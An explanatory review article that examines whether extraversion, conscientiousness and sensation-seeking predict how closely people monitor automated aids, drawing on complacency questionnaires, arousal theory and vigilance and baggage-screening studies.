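# Do extraversion, conscientiousness and sensation-seeking predict how closely people monitor automated systems?

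## Monitoring automation and measuring personality

In research on automation, monitoring means checking an automated aid's behaviour or output to catch its errors. An automated aid is a machine that does part of a task, or advises on it, while a person remains responsible for the result. Examples include autopilots, alarm systems and programs that mark suspicious shadows on X-rays. People differ in how closely they monitor such aids, and since the early 1990s psychologists have asked whether personality explains part of the difference. Researchers have repeatedly considered three traits, expecting introverts to monitor better than extraverts, conscientious people to check more than careless ones, and people who crave excitement to check less than those who do not.

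In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The volunteers kept the aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The system occasionally missed a fault, which is an example of an automation failure: an event that an automated system misses or gets wrong and that the person should catch. The researchers counted how many of the missed faults the volunteers found.

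### How researchers measure monitoring

Part of monitoring happens in a person's head, so researchers have to measure something that should accompany it. They often use the detection rate, the share of automation failures that the person catches. This is only a loose guide to how often someone checks. If a faulty gauge stays in the red for ten seconds, someone who glances at it every ten seconds and someone who glances every two seconds will both score 100 per cent, though one checks five times as often. Someone who looks only every twenty seconds will still catch about half the faults by chance. A person can also look straight at a gauge and fail to take in its reading. A good automated aid makes the score coarse as well. If the aid handles 18 faults out of 20, the person has only two to catch and can score only 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

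Response time does separate the two people who scored 100 per cent. When faults arrive at random moments, the person who looks every ten seconds finds them after five seconds on average, while the other finds them after one. But response time also includes the time needed to recognise a fault and react to it, which varies between people for reasons unrelated to checking. It also leaves out the worst lapses, because it can be measured only for faults that the person caught.

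Experimenters can plant wrong advice in an automated aid and count how often people disagree with it. This count is an imperfect measure of how closely people check the evidence, because someone who overrules the aid may just dislike taking advice from a machine, and someone who follows it may have checked and made the same mistake.

How often people look at the raw data is the measure closest to the definition of monitoring. Researchers count these looks with an eye tracker, or with a screen on which people must click to see the data. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites three eye-tracking studies that linked missed automation failures to fewer looks at the part of the screen showing the automated process. But people can look at a gauge without paying attention to it. In two other experiments the paper reviews, people still missed failures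 when the automated task was at the centre of the display.

Some studies instead record how much time people give to another task. A driver who reads a message while the car steers is not watching the road for those seconds, but this measure does not detect when a driver with nothing to read stops watching. Merritt and colleagues mention a study in which airline pilots described an almost irresistible urge to let their thoughts drift.

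### Automation complacency

Automation complacency means checking an automated aid less than the situation calls for and missing its failures as a result. The word "complacency" came from aviation, where it first meant a state of mind. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from American flight crews, defined it as self-satisfaction based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", and the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener called it "a low index of suspicion".

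Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, reproduce one of those incident reports. Air traffic control had told a crew to descend to 24,000 feet by a certain point. The captain then entered a new cruise altitude and speed in the flight computer, which erased the programmed restriction. Neither pilot had the page open that would have shown this. The aircraft eased its descent and crossed the point 1,000 feet too high. The captain thought the crew had grown "moderately complacent" because they trusted the aircraft to meet any restriction they had programmed.

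Later researchers based the definition on behaviour instead of attitude. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, is the usual reference. Merritt and colleagues draw three conditions from it: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person checks it less often than some proper standard requires, and performance suffers as a result. The person can miss a failure, respond late, or act wrongly on the aid's bad advice.

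The 1993 flight simulation shows when this happens. For some volunteers, the automatic system's reliability, meaning the percentage of engine faults it caught, stayed constant at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were finding substantially fewer of its failures than people with the variable one. When the experimenters then removed the flying and fuel tasks, leaving only the gauges to monitor, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the system's reliability.

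Competition for attention explains this pattern. Neglecting the steering has an immediate visible effect, whereas neglecting a dependable aid usually has no consequence, since most checks confirm that nothing is wrong. People's attention therefore shifts towards the manual work. When there is no manual work, checking the gauges doesn't take attention away from anything else. High reliability makes the shift stronger. In another experiment that Merritt and colleagues cite, people caught more failures when the aid was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand.

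Parasuraman and Manzey point out that such a strategy may be rational. This makes complacency hard to diagnose, because a sensible person who rarely checks a nearly perfect aid will sometimes miss a failure. Some researchers have inferred complacency from the miss itself, which Merritt and colleagues regard as circular. The alternative is to work out how often a person should check and compare that with how often they do. Few settings supply such a standard, and most studies of personality lack one. Those studies can show that one kind of person checks or detects failures less than another, but not whether anyone checked too little.

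Complacency differs from poor performance on a vigilance task, which is a long, monotonous task of detecting rare signals, such as occasional blips on a radar screen, usually without an automated aid. As the task goes on, people tend to detect fewer signals or respond more slowly, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. People doing a vigilance task have too little to do, while people in the flight simulation have a lot to do and must decide how much of it to interrupt. The two situations overlap, since Merritt and colleagues note that sustained monitoring of automation can count as a vigilance task, but a trait that helps in one may not help in the other.

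Trust is a separate concept, an attitude towards the aid that researchers usually measure by asking people about it. One experiment in Merritt and colleagues' review found that people who trust an aid more tend to monitor it less effectively. But operators may also neglect an aid they distrust because they are overloaded, or check one they trust completely because they are careful. Some writers don't separate trust from complacency. For example, Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, quotes a paper that equates complacency with "human over-trust in computers".

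### How to read a correlation

Most findings about personality and monitoring are correlations. A correlation, written *r*, is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures vary together. To calculate it, a researcher converts each person's two scores to standard deviations above or below the average, multiplies the two together, and averages the products across people. The correlation is positive if people who are above average on one measure tend to be above average on the other, and negative if they tend to be below average on the other. A value near 0 means the measures have little or no straight-line relation.

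The square of *r* is the share of variance that the two measures have in common, so a trait that correlates .30 with monitoring accounts for 9 per cent of the differences between people in monitoring. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the upper half on the trait has a 50 per cent chance of being in the upper half on monitoring when *r* = 0, a 53 per cent chance when it is .10, and a 60 per cent chance when it is .30. An employer who chose operators by a trait that correlated .30 with monitoring would do only slightly better than by choosing at random.

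The correlation coefficient *r* varies widely from one small sample to the next. When the true correlation is zero, 95 per cent of samples of 24 people will give an *r* between roughly −.40 and .40. With 475 people, the range narrows to about ±.09.

### The three traits and their questionnaires

Extraversion runs from reserved (introverted) to sociable, lively and assertive (extraverted). Conscientiousness is the tendency to be careful, dutiful, orderly and persistent. Both belong to the Big Five, the broad traits that psychologists identified by finding which descriptions of people go together. The others are agreeableness, openness to experience, and neuroticism, which is the tendency to feel anxiety and other unpleasant emotions. Big Five questionnaires vary greatly in length. The Big Five Inventory has 44 items, according to the Catalogue of Mental Health Measures' *Common measures of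 personality and temperament*, while the revised NEO Personality Inventory has 240.

Many of the older studies of monitoring relied instead on the inventories of Hans Eysenck, the psychologist who did most to establish extraversion as a basic dimension of personality. His idea that extraverts need more outside stimulation than introverts lies behind much of the research. The content of his extraversion scale changed over time, which complicates comparisons between studies. Revelle traces the changes in *Extraversion and Impulsivity*. The Eysenck Personality Inventory of 1964 had 24 extraversion items, mostly about sociability and impulsivity (the tendency to act hastily). The psychologist J. P. Guilford objected that this was a "shotgun marriage" of two different traits. The Eysenck Personality Questionnaire of 1975 dropped seven of the nine impulsivity items, kept one in the extraversion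 scale and moved one to a new scale for psychoticism, Eysenck's name for a tough-minded, aggressive disregard for convention.

In a 1984 comparison that Revelle cites, extraversion on the older inventory correlated .58 with Guilford's measure of sociability and .61 with his measure of carefree, unrestrained behaviour. Extraversion on the newer questionnaire correlated .81 with sociability and .41 with carefree, unrestrained behaviour. Which of two people scores as more extraverted could therefore depend on the version they filled in.

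Big Five scales lean further towards the sociable side. According to Wilt and Revelle's *Extraversion*, extraversion in the revised NEO inventory comprises warmth, gregariousness, assertiveness, activity, excitement seeking and positive emotion. Impulsivity falls mainly under neuroticism in that inventory, and some related items go with low conscientiousness. If introverts on the 1964 inventory turn out to monitor better, this may be because they are less hasty. A Big Five questionnaire might score the same people as conscientious, so the choice of questionnaire can affect which trait appears to predict monitoring.

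Sensation-seeking is the tendency to seek varied, novel and intense experience. Researchers usually measure it with Marvin Zuckerman's Sensation Seeking Scale, which includes susceptibility to boredom, a tendency that may well make it harder to monitor a machine that rarely fails. Sensation-seeking is not fully separate from the other traits. The University of Oxford's *The development and measurement of personality* treats the scale as a measure of some aspects of extraversion, and the NEO inventory's excitement-seeking items measure something similar. Wilt and Revelle cite analyses in which sensation-seeking was more closely related to extraversion, while some forms of impulsivity were more closely related to conscientiousness. They also cite a 2014 study which found that sensation-seeking overlaps with extraversion but is not merely a part of it.

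### Questionnaires for complacency potential

Some researchers have tried to measure complacency potential, a person's general tendency towards automation complacency, instead of broad traits. Singh and colleagues published the first such questionnaire, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, in 1993. They wrote 100 statements about automation, and four readers who knew the incident reports picked 20. Four of the 20 are fillers, so some papers describe a 16-item scale and others a 20-item one. Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 5, giving totals from 16 to 80. The 139 students in the original sample averaged about 58, and the 44 who filled it in again three months later gave much the same answers (*r* = .87).

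A typical statement is "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." Hardly any of the scale's items concern checking. Singh and colleagues knew they were measuring an attitude, and argued that it would lead to complacent behaviour only in combination with conditions such as high workload, fatigue or inexperience. But a favourable view of cash machines is very different from a habit of ignoring gauges. Several of the technologies in the items, including video recorders and library card catalogues, have also dropped out of use.

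Merritt and colleagues set out to replace it with ten new statements, none tied to a particular device, which they gave to 475 people recruited online. The answers fell into two weakly correlated groups (*r* = .14). Five statements concerned using automation to lighten a workload, and the other five concerned monitoring, for example "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." People who agreed with the workload statements tended to trust machines more in general (*r* = .56), as did people who scored high on the 1993 scale (.54). Agreement with the monitoring statements was only weakly correlated with this general trust (.16), which supports the distinction between trusting an aid and being willing to leave it unchecked.

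The respondents also imagined that they were very busy and rated how often they would monitor automation in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car, from "never" to "constantly". The monitoring statements predicted these ratings (*r* = −.38, or 14 per cent of the variance) and the 1993 scale did not (*r* = −.08). The −.38 comes from the paper's full table of correlations. The abstract gives the correlation as −.42, but that is a coefficient from a regression that controlled for the other complacency scores. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the relationship. Going by the wording of the items, people who thought monitoring unnecessary said they would do less of it.

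That result is only modest support for the questionnaire, because respondents gave their opinion about checking and predicted their own checking in the same sitting, so the two answers were bound to be similar. Nobody in the study monitored anything. *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh, 1993) also reports a correlation of −.42, but it is between the older scale and the failures people actually detected, and it holds only for those with high complacency scores in a group of 24.

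## Why personality might affect monitoring

The best-known reason for expecting personality to affect monitoring is that introverts need less stimulation than extraverts. Someone watching a reliable autopilot has little to see or do, so a person who needs a lot of stimulation may get drowsy or look for something more interesting. Revelle, Anderson and Humphreys, in *Empirical Tests and Theoretical Extensions of Arousal-Based Theories of Personality*, reduce the theory behind this to two claims: introverts are more aroused than extraverts, and performance improves with arousal up to a point and then gets worse.

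### Eysenck's theory of arousal

Arousal is the general level of physiological and mental activation, from deep drowsiness to extreme excitement. In *The Biological Basis of Personality* (1967), Hans Eysenck traced extraversion to the ascending reticular activating system, a brainstem network that keeps the cortex awake and alert. He thought that this network needs more stimulation to become active in extraverts, so their arousal at rest is low and they seek company, novelty and excitement to raise it. Introverts are already more aroused and have less reason to seek these things.

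Evidence that extraverts are less aroused at rest is weak. Most studies have recorded the brain's electrical activity in fewer than 100 people, and their results conflict. In *The Big Five Personality Traits and Brain Arousal in the Resting State*, Jawinski, Markett and colleagues (2021) recorded 468 adults in Leipzig as they lay in a dim room for 20 minutes with their eyes closed. A program classified each second of the recording on a scale from active wakefulness to the onset of sleep. More extraverted people drifted towards sleep slightly faster (*r* = −.14), but the correlation was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, time of day and the number of tests they had run.

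The correlation between extraversion and arousal is so weak that it could produce only a small effect on monitoring. If arousal correlated .30 with monitoring, the correlation between extraversion and monitoring due to arousal would be about −.14 × .30, or −.04. The link between extraversion and arousal may be stronger in other groups, since the Leipzig volunteers were 58 years old on average and the same team had earlier found larger arousal effects in younger adults.

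### The inverted U

The second claim is that performance plotted against arousal forms an upside-down U. Drowsy people perform badly, moderately aroused people perform best, and very excited people perform badly. Psychologists usually call this the Yerkes–Dodson law, after a 1908 experiment, but Nieuwenhuis (2024) points out in *Arousal and performance* that Yerkes and Dodson did not measure arousal. They gave mice electric shocks for entering the wrong one of two boxes and recorded how quickly the mice learned to choose correctly. With two to four mice per condition, they found that the best shock strength was lower when the boxes were harder to tell apart. Donald Hebb proposed the curve for arousal and performance in 1955.

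Good evidence that people perform best at moderate arousal is recent. In *A disinhibitory circuit mechanism explains a general principle of peak performance* (2024), Beerendonk, Mejías and colleagues describe the earlier findings in humans as "mixed at best". Their volunteers each made about 3,500 judgements about sights and sounds partly hidden by noise, while the researchers measured their pupils, which widen as arousal rises. The volunteers were most accurate and responded fastest when their pupils were medium-sized.

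### Two people in a control room

A made-up example shows how the two claims combine. Suppose arousal runs from 0 to 10 and a person's monitoring score is 100 − 2 × (arousal − 5)², which peaks at 100 when arousal is 5. Resting arousal is 4 for an introvert and 2 for an extravert.

On a night shift in a quiet control room, the steady gauges add only 1 point of arousal. The introvert's arousal is then 5, for a score of 100, and the extravert's is 3, for a score of 92. In a noisy control room, ringing telephones and talking colleagues add 4 points. The introvert's arousal is then 8, which is past the peak, for a score of 82, and the extravert's is 6, for a score of 98.

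Whether introverts or extraverts monitor better therefore depends on how stimulating the workplace is, and a study that mixed quiet and noisy workplaces might find no correlation even if the theory were right. Revelle and colleagues regard such apparently inconsistent results as support for the theory, but this flexibility also makes it hard to refute. If introverts do better, a researcher can say they were near the peak, and if they do worse, that they had passed it. A fair test must specify in advance which conditions are dull and which are too stimulating.

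Who does better also depends on where the peak is. Nieuwenhuis notes that the best level of arousal is higher for easier tasks. If checking the gauges is easy and the peak in the example moves from 5 to 8, the introvert scores higher in both rooms, by 82 to 50 in the quiet one and by 100 to 92 in the noisy one.

For some kinds of monitoring, performance may never decline as arousal rises. Revelle and colleagues propose that arousal steadily improves people's readiness to take in information and respond to it but steadily impairs short-term memory, so performance follows an inverted U only on tasks that need both. Someone waiting for a warning light mainly needs to stay ready, so more arousal should keep helping. Someone checking whether an autopilot is following an instruction from air traffic control must also remember the instruction, which too much arousal could make harder. On this view,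 noise should harm introverts' monitoring only when the work requires short-term memory.

A deeper problem is that the peak may move with a person's usual arousal. In *Adaptive arousal regulation*, Beerendonk, Mejías and colleagues (2025) tested 28 people on separate days with a placebo and with atomoxetine, a drug that raised their heart rate, blood pressure and pupil size. On the drug, the whole curve shifted upwards along the arousal scale, so people still did best near the middle of their new, higher range. If the brain adjusts to lifelong differences in the same way, introverts and extraverts each have a peak suited to their own resting level. In the control-room example, with each person's peak 1 point above rest, both would score 100 in the quiet room and 82 in the noisy one. However, the experiment measured changes within each person over a few hours, not differences between introverts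 and extraverts.

### How the explanation reached automation

Researchers first applied Eysenck's theory to vigilance tasks. They had begun applying it to automation by 1993, when Singh gave the Eysenck Personality Inventory to the 24 people in the flight-simulation study of monitoring failures. According to Drzakowski's *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (2005), Raja Parasuraman and E. A. Byrne suggested in a 2003 textbook chapter on automation in aviation that introverts' lesser need for stimulation might explain the moderate correlations some studies had found between introversion and monitoring performance.

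The chapter made this suggestion tentatively, while discussing other people's findings. It cited work on vigilance tasks, from 1976 and 1982, to show that some people monitor automation more diligently than others. Based on the suggestion, Drzakowski predicted that introverts would monitor an automatic luggage screener more closely than extraverts, but her experiment found no significant effect of extraversion.

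Monitoring an automated aid differs greatly from a vigilance task because the operator often has other work to do. In the flight simulation, for example, steering was more stimulating than watching gauges that rarely changed. If extraverts need stimulation, as the theory holds, they might give steering too much attention and neglect the gauges. But steering should also keep them alert, which would shrink the usual difference in alertness between extraverts and introverts.

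### Boredom and sensation-seeking

Marvin Zuckerman's account of sensation-seeking grew out of his studies of sensory deprivation, in which volunteers spend hours with almost nothing to see or hear. He proposed that people differ in the level of stimulation at which they feel and function best. A dependable machine offers little novelty, so a sensation-seeker should tire of watching it sooner than other people do. A bored sensation-seeker looks for relief in conversation, a telephone or some other part of the job, and so checks the machine less often. This argument doesn't require low arousal, because a person can be wide awake and still bored. Zuckerman also counted a willingness to take risks as part of sensation-seeking, and someone who doesn't mind risk may worry less about missing a failure.

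But boredom can also make people rely less on automation. *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020), a report for the US Air Force, suggests that people prone to boredom might create more work for themselves and use the automation less. It cites a study which found that pilots often lower the level of automation to stay engaged when they have little to do. A bored driver might take over the steering, which leaves no automated steering to monitor, or might pick up a phone and miss a steering failure. The effect of sensation-seeking on monitoring should therefore depend on what other activities are available.

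### The argument from conscientiousness

Conscientious people might monitor more closely because they care whether the job is done properly. Drzakowski argues that they will check an automated aid to make sure the result is correct. Brady and colleagues consider separate parts of conscientiousness. They cite a suggestion that carefulness and perseverance help people stay vigilant, and that impulse control helps them keep their attention on the task.

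Closer checking does not always improve performance. Brady and colleagues mention one study in which conscientiousness seemed to go with relying too little on an autonomous system. Conscientiousness could also reduce monitoring, if operators who care about the whole job focus on their manual work instead of an aid that has made no errors so far. The argument that conscientious people monitor more closely is most convincing when they know that catching the aid's errors is an important part of their work.

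### The objection that monitoring is hard work

The need-for-stimulation explanation assumes that monotonous watching is too unstimulating to keep people alert. Grier, Warm and colleagues, in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003), present evidence that people find such work demanding. They asked 64 students to act as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. The students saw 20 images of parts a minute, each for a fifth of a second. One part in 20 was defective, with one of its dots slightly out of place. Half the students pressed a key for each defective part. The other half pressed it only for good parts, a version that other researchers had designed to make the work more mindless.

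Detection fell over the session in both groups. Half the students in each group then rated their workload, on average near the upper end of the scale and far above the ratings of students who had sorted playing cards. The others completed a stress questionnaire before and after the session. By the end, they were more distressed than the questionnaire's norm and more worried about how well they were doing than when they began. Grier and colleagues conclude that people work hard at such tasks and miss more signals as they use up a limited supply of mental resources. If so, a dull room may not be why extraverts miss signals.

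The comparison with card sorting exaggerates the contrast, since the card sorters worked for only four minutes. Students also ended the session below the norm on the stress questionnaire's measure of task engagement, which combines alertness with motivation and concentration. This result is consistent with the arousal theory. People can be both strained and sluggish, as when a driver fights off sleep, and part of the effort may go into staying awake.

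One reply to Grier and colleagues is that people with low arousal can make up for it by trying harder, so they may perform as well as anyone else at the start of a task. Revelle's *Personality, motivation, and performance* describes three experiments in which volunteers had to respond as soon as a row of Xs appeared on a screen, after waits of 1 to 11 seconds. The task lasted 12 to 15 minutes. An offer of $10 for scoring in the top third made people faster, but it didn't keep them fast for the whole session. Raising arousal with caffeine did keep people fast, but that was in a separate experiment, so the comparison is loose. These results suggest that extra effort can hide low arousal for a while.

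Extra effort can also hide a difference between people for a whole session. Grier and colleagues cite an experiment in which absent-minded people did as well as others on a vigilance task but found it more demanding. Similarly, an introvert and an extravert might catch the same number of failures while one works much harder.

### Predictions that would separate the explanations

If effort hides the effects of low arousal at first, introverts and extraverts should perform equally well at the start, and the gap between them should grow with time on the task. A ten-minute experiment could easily miss it. The account based on mental resources also predicts that people get worse over time, but under that account extraverts would get worse faster only if they had fewer resources or used them up sooner. Conscientious people should check more than others from the first minute, and their perseverance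 might widen that gap later.

If arousal explains the difference between introverts and extraverts, a more stimulating task should shrink or even reverse it. If people monitor poorly because the task drains their mental resources, giving them more to do should make both groups worse. If some people monitor better because they care about the result, they should keep that advantage in stimulating surroundings. The type of stimulation matters, because noise can distract people as well as arouse them, and a second task takes their eyes off the automated aid.

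Caffeine avoids part of this difficulty because it raises arousal without adding anything to look at. It should help extraverts more than introverts and so remove the gap. If it helps both groups equally, this shows only that caffeine improves monitoring. Experimenters need to control for the time of day, because Revelle and colleagues found that caffeine's effects on impulsive and less impulsive people reversed between morning and evening.

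The most direct test is to measure need for stimulation, for example by letting people choose how much background noise they want while they work. Researchers can then compare introverts and extraverts who have the same need. If need for stimulation explains the difference in monitoring, extraversion should predict monitoring much less well in this comparison, or not at all, a pattern called mediation. A questionnaire that asked about parties and excitement would be a poorer measure, because it would measure extraversion a second time. The correlation between extraversion and monitoring would then shrink whether or not the theory was right.

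## Personality and detection in watch-keeping tasks without automation

Research on vigilance grew out of the Second World War, when the armed forces needed people to watch radar screens for hours without missing faint echoes. Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, which Toth (1960) describes in *Auditory Vigilance as a Function of Introversion-Extroversion*. A pointer jumped round a dial once a second, and volunteers pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed more of these over the two hours, and detection fell most between the first and second half-hours. Some people did far better than others, and because neither eyesight nor intelligence scores explained the difference, psychologists turned to personality.

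### Extraversion

Paul Bakan had found that introverted British sailors missed fewer signals than extraverted ones, but Belton had found no significant difference among American students. To settle the disagreement, Toth had students sit alone for 48 minutes and listen to a recording of digits, one a second. They had to write down every run of odd, even, odd, which occurred only 18 times. The 33 introverts and 33 extraverts, who had scored in the bottom and top 14 per cent on a questionnaire, did not differ significantly in their overall performance or in how fast it declined. When Toth added Belton's 88 students, the two groups still did not differ significantly overall, but the extraverts' performance declined faster.

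Even this modest result probably overstates the difference an employer would see, because Toth and Belton compared people from the two ends of the scale, and most job applicants fall somewhere in the middle. Toth also tested a middle group, whose scores were closer to the extraverts' than to the introverts'.

H. S. Koelega's 1992 meta-analysis, subtitled "30 years of inconsistencies", combined the results of earlier watch-keeping experiments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that it covered 53 studies, and that introverts detected more signals and their performance declined less over time. *Extraversion and performance* (Smulders and Meijer, 2008) describes the same meta-analysis as mild support for Eysenck's theory, with many null results.

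These descriptions are compatible. If the true correlation between extraversion and detection were −.15, for instance, only about one in seven studies of 40 people would find a significant difference, but pooling the studies could still show that introverts detect more signals. However, the many null results make a large effect unlikely.

Like Koelega two years later, Hughes (1990) concluded in *A meta-analysis of introvert/extravert differences in vigilance performance* that introversion predicts how well people monitor. But the effect depended on the measure of performance, and several other variables strengthened or weakened it.

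The choice of measure matters because a vigilance task yields several scores. The hit rate is the share of signals that a person detects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other events that the person mistakes for signals. Someone can raise the hit rate just by pressing the key more freely, so researchers also calculate sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other events. The usual index is

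d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose two people each detect 80 per cent of the signals, but one has a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent and the other a rate of 20 per cent. Their hit rates are identical, while their d′ scores are 2.9 and 1.7. Researchers can also look at response times, or at how any of these scores changes during the session. A trait may be linked to one score and not to the others, and a researcher who tries them all has more chances of finding a link by luck.

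For their own experiment, Smulders and Meijer screened 370 people and kept 22 strong introverts and 21 strong extraverts, who spent 27 minutes pressing a left or right key to match the direction of an arrow made of dots. Half the arrows had stray dots around them, which made them harder to read. Introverts and extraverts did not differ significantly in average speed or accuracy. They differed only in the slowest fifth of responses to the harter arrows, which slowed from 600 to 648 milliseconds during the session in extraverts and quickened from 627 to 613 in introverts.

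The difference appeared where Smulders and Meijer had predicted it would, late in the session and in slow responses. They had excluded nine extraverts and three introverts, nearly all because they could not read the harder arrows, and this may have hidden part of the difference. But a gap of 35 milliseconds after half an hour would rarely matter to someone watching a gauge.

A larger study, *Individual differences in vigilance* (Shaw, Matthews and colleagues, 2010), tested 210 people and also found that extraverts detected somewhat fewer signals. Personality as a whole predicted detection only weakly. Cognitive ability and how engaged people felt in the task were more strongly related to detection.

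Peltier and Becker gave 141 students a task closer to the work of a baggage screener. Each display held 24 small figures, and the students had to decide whether there was a T among the misshapen Ls. One display in ten contained a T, and the students found 40 per cent of the Ts. Extraverts did slightly worse (*r* = −.12), but a correlation that small could easily be chance in a group of this size.

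Extraversion became a significant predictor (β = −.15) once Peltier and Becker controlled for four other measures, including how well each student found Ts when half the displays contained one. Among students who were equally good at finding common targets, the introverts found slightly more of the rare ones. But the researchers had first tried all five Big Five traits and dropped the four that did not improve the model, which tends to make the remaining trait look more predictive than it is. With all five in the model, extraversion narrowly missed significance.

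Lack of sleep may bring out a larger difference. *The trait of Introversion-Extraversion predicts vulnerability to sleep deprivation* describes 23 military personnel who stayed awake for three nights and repeatedly took a test of sustained attention. The more extraverted they were, the more their responses slowed and the more often their attention lapsed, but only on the first night. If low arousal fully explained this, the extraverts should have kept doing worse on the later nights, unless everyone was by then too tired for the difference to show.

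### Conscientiousness

Rose, Murphy and colleagues (2002), in *The role of the Big Five personality factors in vigilance performance*, gave 96 people of college age a fast-paced, 12-minute vigilance task. More conscientious people raised fewer false alarms (*r* = −.275) and had higher sensitivity (*r* = .227). More extraverted people raised slightly more false alarms (*r* = .181). With 96 people, a correlation must reach about .20 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so both results for conscientiousness are significant but the one for extraversion is not.

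The results for conscientiousness are weaker than they look. Rose and colleagues examined five traits and five measures of performance, which makes 25 possible correlations, and about one of these would be expected to exceed .20 by chance. Their volunteers also filled in the personality questionnaire after the task, so those who had just made many mistakes might have rated themselves as less careful. The clearest result concerns false alarms, but a person who rarely presses the key by mistake does not necessarily catch more of the real signals, and missed signals matter most when an autopilot fails.

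Better evidence on misses comes from American airport security officers. Biggs, Clark and Mitroff (2017), in *Who should be searching?*, had officers look for a T among misshapen Ls in 256 displays, half of which contained a T. On average they missed 23 per cent of the Ts. Among the 122 officers who completed the conscientiousness questions, the more conscientious ones tended to miss fewer (*r* = −.25, or about 6 per cent of the variance). Extraversion was almost unrelated to misses (*r* = −.05).

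The link between conscientiousness and misses was significant both for officers with up to three years in the job (*r* = −.39) and for those with six or more (*r* = −.29). Biggs and colleagues then adjusted for how consistently each officer searched and how much longer the officer spent on crowded displays before deciding that there was no T. Conscientiousness still predicted misses among the newer officers, but the link was no longer significant among the experienced ones. The trait could still matter for experienced officers. Conscientious people may miss fewer targets because they search longer and more methodically, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it was meant to isolate.

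Peltier and Becker's students performed a very similar search, but conscientiousness had almost no relation to their accuracy (*r* = −.04). Biggs and colleagues suggest that professionals may differ from undergraduates. The targets were also much rarer in the students' task. In addition, the students answered only four questions about conscientiousness, while the officers answered nine. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matters.

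Conscientiousness may matter more when people are tired. In *Conscientiousness protects visual search performance from the impact of fatigue* (Grady, Cox and colleagues, 2022), 374 students rated their energy from 0 to 100, then played a game in which they searched 72 simulated bags for prohibited items. Students with more energy tended to find more of the items in the less conscientious half of the sample (*r* = .18), but not in the more conscientious half (*r* = −.03).

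The researchers had committed to the main analysis before running it, which rules out much of the usual searching for significant results. But the effect was tiny, at about 1 per cent of the variance, and only just significant (*p* = .043). Grady and colleagues also report a main effect of conscientiousness, which may not apply to a typical student. In a model of this kind, the main effect of one measure describes people who score zero on the other, unless the researchers centre the scores first. Their other figures are consistent with uncentred scores, because the link between energy and accuracy at average conscientiousness works out too weak to match the main effect they report for energy. Conscientiousness may therefore have helped only tired students.

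The students rated their energy once, before they began, so the experiment concerns how energetic people are when they start work, not how they tire during a shift. *The trait of Introversion-Extraversion predicts vulnerability to sleep deprivation* provides a stronger test of fatigue because the researchers controlled how long the military volunteers stayed awake, but that analysis concerned extraversion.

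### Sensation-seeking and impulsivity

Thackray and Touchstone (1980) tested whether personality could identify good monitors for the highly automated air traffic control systems then being planned, in *An Exploratory Investigation of Various Assessment Instruments*, a study for the American aviation authority. Forty-five volunteers watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. They pressed a button when the altitude in the small block of figures beside an aircraft rose above or fell below set limits, which happened 40 times. Almost half the volunteers missed none of the changes and most of the others missed only one or two, so the researchers judged performance by response time.

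They then picked out the ten people who had slowed the most between the first and last half-hours, by 8.1 seconds on average, and the ten who had slowed the least, who had in fact become 2.6 seconds faster. They compared the two groups on 28 measures and found a difference on six. The people who slowed the most

- became more erratic during a 40-minute test of reaction time,
- overlooked more letters in a search task,
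- scored higher on impulsivity,
- found the radar task more monotonous,
- showed a smaller rise in heart-rate variability during the session, and
- scored lower on experience seeking, a part of the Sensation Seeking Scale that covers a taste for novel and unconventional experiences.

Extraversion did not distinguish the people who slowed the most, who averaged 13.8, from the others, who averaged 14.3. The total sensation-seeking score (12.0 and 11.4) and susceptibility to boredom (7.1 and 6.4) did not distinguish them either. The same was true of three scales related to conscientiousness, which measured striving, endurance and a liking for precision.

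The result for experience seeking is the opposite of what the theory predicts, because the people with more appetite for novelty kept up their speed. One passage in the report states the reverse, but the average scores (7.6 for those who slowed the most, 9.9 for the others) and the rest of the discussion support this reading. Thackray and Touchstone attributed the result to chance, partly because unpublished data from one of their earlier studies showed a slight trend in the opposite direction.

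Chance could account for more than that. The researchers counted a difference as significant if the probability of getting one at least as large by chance was up to 10 per cent, twice the usual limit. With 28 measures, about three should pass by chance. When they regrouped the volunteers by average speed over the whole two hours, only two measures passed, and neither was a personality score. Across all 45 people, impulsivity correlated .23 with slowing, which was not significant even by the looser standard.

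Impulsivity still deserves attention, because if haste harms monitoring, the sociability items in Eysenck's older inventory, which Thackray and Touchstone used, will have blurred the effect. Weldon and Shingledecker (2009) report a larger test in *Vigilant Warrior™*, with what appears to be the same 210 students that Shaw and colleagues studied. They combined many questionnaires into four broad factors. An impulsivity factor, based partly on a sensation-seeking scale, correlated −.17 with detection in one version of a 12-minute task and −.13 in another. A factor for vivid, excitable experience, which included other sensation-seeking items, correlated .09 and .05. None of the four correlations was significant, and they are limited evidence about sensation-seeking itself because each factor combines several traits.

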